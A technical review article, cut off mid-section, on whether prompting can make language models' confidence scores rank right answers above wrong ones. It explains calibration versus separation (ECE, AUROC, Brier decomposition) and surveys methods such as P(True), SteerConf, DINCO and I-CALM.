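# The limits of prompting for making a language model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones

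## What it means for confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its answers to questions read much the same whether they are right or wrong. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that a given answer is correct. Accuracy over a whole test doesn't show which answers are likely to be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, that model is much more useful, because users can see which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

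The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask for it in the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model. Some researchers hold that a good prompt is enough to make the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Others find that prompts mostly raise or lower the scores and have much less effect on which answers get the higher ones. Still others argue that the model needs further training on its own graded or sampled answers.

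Much of this disagreement concerns two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and separation. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Separation is the extent to which its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Papers also call this discrimination, failure prediction or, following psychology, metacognitive sensitivity. Confidence scores can have either property without the other, and filtering out errors depends on separation.

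### Five ways to get a confidence score

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes out. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) asked for it as a percentage, a probability between 0 and 1, a letter from A to E, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They mapped the letters and phrases to five values from 0.1 to 0.9. Asking for stated confidence adds only a few tokens and requires no access to the model's internals.

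*Token probability* comes from the model's outputs and not from what it writes about itself. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write $r_t$ for the probability of token number $t$, given the question and the tokens before it. A whole answer of $T$ tokens then has the probability

$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T.$$

Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that the same answer can also be written in many ways, and the probability of one wording is only part of the probability of the answer. They therefore expect this score to be too low.

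*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced *P(True)*. The model first proposes an answer. It is then shown that answer in a further query and asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "true". This probability is still read from the model's outputs, but it is for a verdict on the answer, so the different ways of writing the answer no longer matter.

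*Consistency* requires repeated runs. One puts the same question to the model $K$ times with some randomness in the generation, and counts how many of the answers $a_i$ agree with the answer $\hat{a}$ under evaluation, often the most frequent one:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

The result is coarse when $K$ is small. Five samples allow only steps of 0.2.

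A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, in which the probe averages the activations over all tokens of the text and takes a weighted sum of the result. Training sets the weights using answers that someone has already graded, and leaves the language model unchanged.

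These methods can disagree sharply about the same answer. Torrielli and colleagues studied activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, on a task where the oracle had to name a hidden word. In two cases, one right and one wrong, the oracle's stated confidence was 100%. Agreement across twenty sampled answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

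### What counts as prompting alone

A method counts as prompting alone if it uses one or a few text queries, changes no weights and trains no classifier. Asking the model to state its confidence is the clearest example, even if the prompt is long, includes worked examples or asks the model to reason before it gives a number. P(True) also qualifies, although it requires access to the output probabilities, which not every service provides. The token probability of the answer technically qualifies too, but it doesn't involve asking about confidence, so it is more useful as a baseline for measuring what asking adds. Probes don't qualify because they train a classifier, and fine-tuning doesn't because it trains the model further and changes its weights.

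Repeated sampling is a borderline case of prompting. It needs only text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists most consistency methods as black-box (requiring only the model's written output) and training-free. But the information comes from how much the answers vary, not from the wording of the request. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating methods that elicit the model's own assessment from methods that analyse variation across responses. Repeated sampling also takes more computation. For models that write out long reasoning before they answer, each extra sample is another full reasoning trace, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues,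 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each.

Prompts chosen with labelled data are also a borderline case, because finding them requires graded answers, as fine-tuning does. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026), a second language model runs the target model on a set of questions with known answers, receives a report on recurring failures and on the quality of the stated confidence, rewrites the prompt, and repeats. The method keeps the version that performs best on another labelled set. No weights change, and the finished prompt is ordinary text. A gain from such a search is evidence of what a prompt can achieve, but weaker evidence that a person without labels could have written that prompt.

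### Measuring calibration and separation

The standard measures take two entries for each answer $i$: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$ that occurs,

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from this ideal. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between the share of right answers and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

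$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The value can change with the number of bins, which varies between studies. Yang and colleagues used twenty, and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) used ten.

For separation the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of drawing it, but there is a simpler reading. Sarfati and colleagues describe it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $c^{+}$ for the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ for that of the wrong one,

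$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. Some papers omit the formula's last term, which gives half credit for ties, but *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) makes it explicit. The term matters for stated confidence because models tend to repeat a few high values, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

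### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 95% confidence in six of its answers, four of which are right, and 85% confidence in the other four, two of which are right.

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. In 8 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 85%. In 4, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, and the other 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(8 + 6)/24 = 0.58$, a little better than chance. For calibration, the answers at 95% are right 67% of the time, a gap of 28 points, and the answers at 85% are right half the time, a gap of 35 points. Weighting these gaps by the number of answers at each level, six and four, gives an ECE of 0.31.

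Suppose that adding a sentence urging caution to the prompt makes the model give 67% wherever it gave 95%, and 50% wherever it gave 85%. ECE drops to 0.002, so by that measure the new prompt is an almost complete success. But the two answers in each of the 24 pairs still rank the same way against each other, so AUROC is still 0.58. The user learns that the model deserved less trust overall, but nothing more about which four answers are wrong.

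Suppose instead that the confidences stay at 95% and 85%, but one of the two wrong answers at 95% gets 85%. The upper group now holds four right answers and one wrong, and the lower group holds two right and three wrong. Of the 24 pairs, 12 are in the correct order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order, which gives $17/24 = 0.71$. ECE barely changes, falling from 0.31 to 0.30, so a developer who tracked only ECE would adopt the cautious prompt and reject this change.

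Applying any strictly increasing function $f$ to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because $f(c^{+}) > f(c^{-})$ exactly when $c^{+} > c^{-}$, and ties stay ties. Examples include subtracting twenty points from every score, halving every score, and temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant. The function must be *strictly* increasing because one that maps both 95% and 85% to 60% erases the order between them.

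That flattened score of 60% is also the model's overall accuracy. A model that gives 60% to every answer and is right on 60% of them has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Yang and colleagues call such a constant score perfectly calibrated "but barely informative". Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine the opposite case, a participant who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Separation is perfect, but with six right answers out of ten, ECE would be 0.40, worse than in the original example.

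Rewording a prompt may lower some confidence scores more than others, and it may change the answers themselves, so its effect may not be a simple rescaling of the scores. Whether the new wording better ranks right answers above wrong ones has to be tested directly, because a lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't establish that the ranking has improved.

### The Brier score and its two parts

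Many papers report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Unlike ECE, it responds to separation as well as to calibration, and it is possible to say exactly how. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes a few lines. Suppose the model uses only the values $p_1, \ldots, p_K$. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with value $p_k$, let $q_k$ be the share of those that are right, and let $\bar{y}$ be overall accuracy. Within group $k$ the mean squared error is

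$$q_k(p_k - 1)^2 + (1 - q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k).$$

The term $(p_k - q_k)^2$ is the squared calibration gap of the group. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ is the error that would remain if the group had exactly the right number on it. Averaged over groups, this remainder equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the $q_k$ around $\bar{y}$, and so

$$\text{Brier} = C - R + U.$$

Here $C = \sum_k w_k(p_k - q_k)^2$ is the calibration term, the average squared gap. The resolution, $R = \sum_k w_k(q_k - \bar{y})^2$, is the spread just mentioned, and $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ is called the uncertainty.

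The calibration part is also known as reliability. Resolution is the part that relates to separation, because it is large when groups of answers with different confidence values also differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, and in the ten-answer example it is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ throughout. The remaining values are as follows.

| Confidence values | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Calibration part | Resolution |
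|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.331 | 0.097 | 0.007 |
| 67% and 50% (cautious prompt) | 0.58 | 0.002 | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% and 85%, one wrong answer moved down | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The cautious prompt cuts the Brier score by 0.097 without improving resolution. Moving the wrong answer multiplies resolution by six but cuts the Brier score by only 0.018. The constant 60%, which is useless for finding errors, has a much lower Brier score than the original scores. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence can reduce its Brier score so much that, without the breakdown, a fall in the score is poor evidence of better separation. It is not firm evidence of better calibration either, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against reading it that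 way. The last row has a lower Brier score than the first, although its calibration part is higher.

A prompt that changes a model's accuracy also changes the uncertainty term of its Brier score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that, with GPT-5 as the prompt engineer, their method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 55.5% to 68.4% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining evidence from several texts. The Brier score improved greatly, from 0.438 to 0.241, but a constant confidence of 68.4% on the same final answers would have scored better still, at $0.684 \times 0.316 = 0.216$. The stated confidence scores may well have ranked right answers somewhat above wrong ones, but the Brier score alone can't show whether they did.

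Resolution also differs from AUROC because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that is wrong every time has the highest possible resolution, because its scores separate the cases perfectly but in reverse order. Its AUROC would be 0. The decomposition is exact only if answers in the same group share the same score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sorted scores into ten equal-width bins, and the recombined parts differed from the true Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. Wide bins can hide more than that, because they would put the 99% and 100% of the Servajeans' imagined participant into one bin and give a resolution of zero for a perfect separation.

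### What separation is good for

Most practical uses of confidence depend on sorting answers. A system that abstains withholds its lowest-confidence answers. A router keeps the easy questions on a cheap model and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive model. People who have time to check only part of the output can use the confidence scores to choose which answers to check.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, which concerns models that mark students' answers, includes a measure suited to such decisions, the share of cases that a school could automate while keeping accuracy on them above a target. If the target for the ten answers is 75%, none can be automated with the original scores, because accepting the upper group gives 67% accuracy and accepting all ten gives 60%. The cautious prompt does not change this. After the single wrong answer moves to the lower group, four of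 the five answers in the upper group are right, so half of the ten can be accepted without a check. The human reviewer also benefits, because checking the lower group now finds three errors in five answers instead of two in four.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless judge AUROC to be less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. That is a fair view for a person who sees one answer marked "95%" and has only that number to go on. Levels also matter to anyone who fixes a threshold in advance. A rule that accepts answers above 80% would accept all ten of the original answers, and none after the cautious prompt. But a wrong level is comparatively easy to correct from outside the model. Someone with a set of graded answers can find that this model's answers at 95% are right 67% of the time, and then relabel them or move the threshold. Relabelling would still not show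 which two of the six answers at 95% are wrong.

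## The case that better prompts are enough

The case for prompting rests on the claims that a language model contains usable information about which of its answers are wrong, and that the plain question "how confident are you?" is a poor way to get it. If both are true, a low AUROC for stated confidence is a fault of the question, and rewording a question takes much less work than training a model.

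A prompt may improve AUROC by changing how confidence ranks the answers, though lowering every score equally would leave the ranking as it was. Many answers share the same stated confidence, and a prompt that separates them may rank more of the wrong ones below the right ones. A prompt can also reorder answers by lowering confidence more on some questions than on others, for instance by having the model consider rival answers.

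### From P(True) to several guesses

When Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in 2022, the quality of the score already depended on how they prompted the model. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the questions came in a suitable format, which suggested using P(True) to put open questions into such a format too. The model's verdicts on its answers improved when the prompt also showed it several of its own sampled answers.

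By 2023 the most widely used models had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards responses people prefer. This tends to damage the calibration of token probabilities because it pushes the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models could still state good confidence scores. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Most of the companies behind these models didn't release token probabilities, so the baseline was how consistently a model gave the same answer over ten samples.

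With the simplest prompt, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. With another, it gave several guesses in one response, each with a probability, and the guess with the highest probability became its answer. The second prompt drew on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 0.140 when confidence was estimated from consistency across repeated samples, 0.068 with one guess and 0.054 with four. Both prompts needed only one call per question and no graded answers.

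Tian and colleagues also warned that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power", and reported a separation measure beside it. They called it AUC, but it isn't AUROC. It ranks answers by confidence, works out the accuracy of the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averages the results. With random confidence it equals the model's overall accuracy, so it rises when the answers improve as well as when the ranking does. On SciQ the two measures part ways:

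| Model | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | Selective accuracy, one guess | Selective accuracy, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

Asking for four guesses cut expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 40% on every model, but average selective accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.721. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.389 to 0.203, while its selective accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.455. The well-known benefit of asking for several guesses is therefore better calibration.

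The same tables offer better support for the case when they compare asking a model for its confidence with sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's selective accuracy rose from 0.462 with sampling to 0.622 with one stated confidence, and Claude 2's rose from 0.319 to 0.573. This is probably because a model can repeat a popular misconception in all ten samples, which makes it look certain. Some of the gain could also come from the two methods producing different answers, since selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are correct. Claude 1 showed no gain.

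### Asking under several framings

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models follow instructions about how confident to be. The method puts each question to the model five times, with prompts that range from "very cautious" to "very confident" and the ordinary prompt in the middle. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reimplements the method and gives the wording of the prompts. The cautious prompt tells the model that it is making important decisions and "should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The confident prompt warns against giving a right answer with low confidence. The "very cautious" version adds that the model should give low confidence on almost everything, and the "very confident" version adds that it should give high confidence on almost everything.

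Each call returns an answer and a stated confidence. The method then computes three quantities: the mean $\mu$ of the five confidences, the share $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ of the five answers that match the most common one, and a stability term based on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the confidences. The final score is their product:

$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}.$$

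Suppose the five confidences for a question are 60%, 70%, 90%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean confidence is 0.82, the agreement is 0.8 and the stability term is 0.85, and their product is 0.56. A second question, with confidences of 90%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% and full agreement, scores 0.90. The ordinary prompt alone, which gives the middle value in each list, would have scored the two questions 90% and 95%. A last step uses the combined score to choose which of the five answers to return.

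SteerConf raised GPT-4's average AUROC over seven benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.811 when the model reasoned step by step. The method needs five calls and no graded answers. But its confidence score includes agreement between answers, which five calls with the ordinary prompt would also provide. Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on five benchmarks. GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.564 with plain stated confidence, 0.730 with five identical prompts and 0.754 with SteerConf, so repetition alone accounts for most of the improvement. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745, so SteerConf's framings and its way of combining them contributed about half of the improvement.

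The 2.4-point margin on GPT-3.5 deserves little weight. The paper reports that model's plain-prompt AUROC on business ethics questions as 0.652 in one comparison and 0.560 in another, so reruns or changes in set-up can shift a result by more than that margin.

One of their examples isolates the effect of the wording. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time, and its AUROC was 0.503. The very cautious prompt alone raised AUROC by 29%. Answers that still got 100% were then right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% were right about 10% of the time. If the case for prompting is right, this is how a prompt should work. The model's scores had clustered at the top of the scale, and an instruction to use low values made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the example covers only one model on one task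 and was chosen as an illustration.

### Asking about rival answers separately

DINCO, from Wang and Stengel-Eskin's *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), targets a more specific fault. They argue that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model has little information about a claim, putting the claim in the prompt raises its confidence in it. In their example, a model gives 60% to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Either number looks reasonable alone, but they add up to more than 100% for two claims that can't both be true.

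The method therefore has the model generate rival answers and asks about each one in a separate query. If $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(c)$ the confidence in a rival $c$, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\bigr)}.$$

The weights $w_c$ come from a separate small model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They shrink a rival's contribution if it repeats another rival or doesn't conflict with the original answer. In the birth-year example, the total is 1.2 and the answer drops from 60% to 50%. On a question where the model gives the answer 60% and its only rival 5%, the total stays below 1 and the answer keeps its 60%, so two answers that were tied now have different scores. The method needs separate queries because a model that sees all the candidates at once can use arithmetic to make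 its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the conflict.

DINCO then averages this corrected confidence with consistency. Wang and Stengel-Eskin limited it to ten calls, half for rivals and half for samples, and used no graded answers. On TriviaQA with four open models, average AUROC was 0.766 for P(True), 0.772 for consistency with ten samples, 0.824 for the corrected confidence alone and 0.849 for the full method. The result for the corrected confidence alone matters most for the argument, because it doesn't use agreement between samples and still beats P(True) on every model. DINCO also produced far fewer ties. For one of the models, 67% of pairs of answers had different P(True) values, compared with 99.8% with DINCO.

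The method's gain over plain P(True) depended on more than prompts. Without the small contradiction-detecting model, the corrected confidence on that same language model fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below the 0.817 of plain P(True). These versions also use probabilities from the model's outputs, so for services that return only text, the method asks for a list of rival answers and a written confidence for each. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this text-only version separated GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones less well than consistency or the several-guesses prompt did. Its AUROC was 0.605, against 0.750 for consistency and 0.632 for the several-guesses prompt. It was better calibrated than both, with an ECE of 0.161 against 0.220 and 0.338.

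### Changing what a single query implies

Other designs avoid repeated calls and instead change the situation that the question describes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made perhaps the smallest such change. In the conversation a chat model receives, each message is labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and the model's own answers are labeled as the assistant's. They moved the answer, unchanged, into the user's message and asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

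Across six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, average confidence fell by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "high". Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively. GPT-5.2 moved in the same direction. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have raised confidence in an answer attributed to the user. The method requires one extra call per answer and no labels.

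The results don't include AUROC, and they look a lot like a general drop in confidence. An overconfident model that lowers every score by 18 points reduces its ECE by the same 18 points, which is almost exactly what happened with percentages. The test design makes this explanation more likely, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question in turn. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, so almost any reduction in confidence would improve calibration. Their plots do show some evidence of separation. A cluster of wrong answers got up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own but close to 0% when presented as the user's, so the reframing lowered confidence in at least those errors. But they found no clear overall difference between right and wrong answers in how confidence shifted.

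*A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the reverse pattern in an experiment at Amazon. Models graded conversations on rating scales and gave a probability for every possible rating. The improved prompt had the model assess each rating, then look for errors in its assessment, and only then give the probabilities. On Amazon's own data, AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.697, while ECE worsened from 0.169 to 0.301. Applying a fixed formula that accounts for the distance between ratings then raised AUROC to 0.740 and brought ECE back to 0.175. The whole method takes one call and needs no graded answers. The model's chosen rating can change along with its confidence, so the comparison isn't purely between two rankings of the same answers.

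*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to act on its confidence, using one prompt that combines a request for a confidence score, a list of payoffs, and five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so a model that maximized its points would answer only when $p$ is above 0.7.

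To see whether the model withheld the right answers or the wrong ones, they made it guess after each "I don't know". Their measure, $J$, is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. It translates directly into AUROC. If one treats "answered" and "withheld" as a confidence score with two levels, counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + J}{2}.$$

Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a simple rule that withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, set to withhold equally many. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, the converted results improved from 0.64 to 0.75 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.66 to 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini. These values describe one cut between answering and withholding, not the whole confidence ranking. For the whole ranking, they report only ECE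 and Brier scores, which improved on all three models. Their headline gain of 28.7% in $J$ is the average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, so most of it comes from the weakest model.

Models don't seem to use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, the break-even probability rises to 0.994, and a model that maximized points would almost never answer. But when GPT-5 mini was given that penalty in a version without the principles, 42.5% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same as the 41.8% with the ordinary penalty. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it should never have answered, yet it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. The payoffs made the model more or less willing to answer, much as an instruction to be careful would. Removing one element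 of the prompt at a time does show some effect on targeting, however. GPT-5 mini's $J$ fell from 0.44 to 0.33 without the payoffs and to 0.38 without the principles.

### Letting a program search for the prompt

If people write poor confidence prompts, an automated search might find better ones. The most thorough attempt among these designs is Reflective Prompt Tuning, by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt. The search needs many labeled questions. For HotPotQA, it used 300 to diagnose failures and another 300 to choose the final prompt. For financial calculations, it used 500 and 300. Using the finished prompt takes one model call per question.

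The prompt it found for HotPotQA contains a rule for the model's confidence: about 0.85 if exactly one unambiguous passage supports the answer, about 0.55 if there are several possible forms of the answer or other minor ambiguity, about 0.35 if the support is partial, and 0.25 or less if it is tenuous. The rule ties the number to features of the evidence that the model can check, rather than to a feeling of certainty, and could plausibly help rank right answers above wrong ones.

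The reported accuracy and Brier scores can't confirm this. On HotPotQA, a constant confidence equal to accuracy would have beaten the final Brier score. The mathematics results are more encouraging, with the task score rising from 58.1% to 70.5% and the Brier score falling from 0.347 to 0.174. If the task score is treated as accuracy, a constant confidence equal to it would have had a Brier score of $0.705 \times 0.295 = 0.208$. By the decomposition of the Brier score, the final confidence scores must then have a resolution of at least $0.208 - 0.174 = 0.034$, so they separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. The starting prompt's resolution is unknown, so the search may have improved resolution or merely preserved it. The gains also depended on a strong model doing the rewriting. With GPT-5 mini in that role, the Brier score on financial calculations fell only from 0.272 to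 0.256.

### Asking about effort and ability

The strongest evidence for the case comes from asking models to rate things other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took their questions from appraisal theory, a branch of psychology that describes how people evaluate situations along several dimensions. After answering a question, each model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it and its ability to do it. Three concerned feeling or motivation: pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The seventh was confidence, always asked last so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings. The prompt didn't define any of these terms. The researchers tested only whether the ratings predict errors, and they take no position on whether a rating of effort reflects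 anything that happens inside the model.

The test covered 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, on 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding and mathematics to translation and understanding people. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones from benchmarks on which current models often fail. With low effort counted as a sign of success, the best single rating beat confidence on standard tasks by 10.1 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while ratings of feeling and motivation predicted little.

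These changes in ranking required no repeated sampling, access to probabilities or change to the model. After the researchers rescaled the ratings to serve as probabilities, effort also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. Effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that require reasoning, which makes some sense because high effort on those tasks is a bad sign. On tasks that require recalling a fact, confidence and ability were each the best predictor more often than effort was.

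A rough calculation suggests that luck explains only a small part of the gain from using the best of the seven ratings. Some of the gain must be luck, because the best rating is known only after the answers have been graded, and the highest of seven noisy numbers tends to be too high. Each model answered about 3,200 questions per difficulty level, so each AUROC has a standard error of about one point. If all seven ratings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would exceed any particular one by about 1.35 standard errors on average, or between one and two points. The reported gains are several times larger.

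Selection causes a more practical problem because the best rating differs between models and tasks. A user without graded answers has to choose one rating in advance, and that choice can at most match the best one. For one small Qwen model, the best predictor wasn't a competence rating. The average gain from always using the effort rating would be a fairer measure, but the headline figures don't include it.

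Two further experiments use a rating chosen beforehand. In one, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared effort and ability with better ways of asking for confidence, taken from an earlier comparison by Xiong and colleagues. These prompts asked the model to reason first, rate each step of its solution, or offer four guesses. On a subset of tasks, ability reached an AUROC of 0.89 for GPT, while the prompts for step-by-step ratings and four guesses reached 0.88 and 0.89. For the open models, effort stayed well ahead, at 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama. The tie on GPT weakens the claim that effort and ability carry special information, but it doesn't weaken the case for prompting, since several different prompts did better than the plain question on that model.

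In the other experiment, models considered one dimension, such as effort or confidence, before each hard question and could then decline to answer. The F1 score measures how well the refusals matched the questions the model would have got wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1, balancing missed errors against needless refusals. Claude scored 0.594 when it thought about effort and 0.487 when it thought about confidence, and DeepSeek scored 0.546 and 0.468. GPT, Gemini and Qwen scored higher with effort by about 0.01 or less, while Llama scored lower, at 0.060 against 0.176. With the dimension chosen in advance, thinking about effort therefore substantially helped two of the six models decide when to decline.

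The main AUROC pools tasks from all eight domains, so a model that reports high effort on every hard mathematics problem and low effort on every easy spelling question will score well, even if its ratings don't separate right mathematics answers from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that ratings might track how hard such questions usually are. But confidence was rarely the best predictor within single domains either, and the competence ratings largely kept their predictive value after controls for text length and outside ratings of task difficulty. Larger models also reported lower effort on the same tasks, which ratings based only on the question's wording wouldn't explain.

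If each rating carries different information, combining them should do better still. The results depend on how one combines them:

| Change in AUROC points from confidence alone | Proprietary, standard | Open, standard | Proprietary, hard | Open, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rating | +10.1 | +8.4 | +6.7 | +8.9 |
| Plain average of the ratings | −12.1 | −6.8 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| Random forest | +3.3 | +9.2 | +8.2 | +14.7 |
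| Gradient boosting | +5.3 | +10.7 | +10.7 | +16.9 |

The last two rows are classifiers built from many decision trees, which learn from graded answers how much weight to give each rating. A plain average, the only combination here that needs no labels, is much worse than confidence alone because the uninformative ratings dilute the useful ones. In the first column, gradient boosting gained only half as much as the best single rating, even though its inputs included every rating. Either the classifier learned poorly or the figure of 10.1 is somewhat too high.

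The gain of 16.9 points on hard tasks therefore depends on training as well as prompting. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it trains a classifier on graded answers, as probing does. A developer who has those answers could also use them to train a probe or fine-tune the model, and so would have to compare the combined ratings with those methods instead of with an untrained confidence score.

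## The case that prompts change the level of confidence more than its order

An instruction such as "be cautious" is the same for every question and gives the model no information about which answers are wrong. A model that follows it may therefore lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This would reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of an overconfident model but leave its AUROC roughly unchanged.

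A simple model makes the argument precise. Let $z$ be a single number that sums up everything the model has computed about whether an answer is right. Suppose that under prompt $p$ it states the confidence

$$c = g_p(z).$$

If $g_p$ is strictly increasing for every prompt, then all prompts rank the answers in the order of $z$, so they all have the same AUROC.

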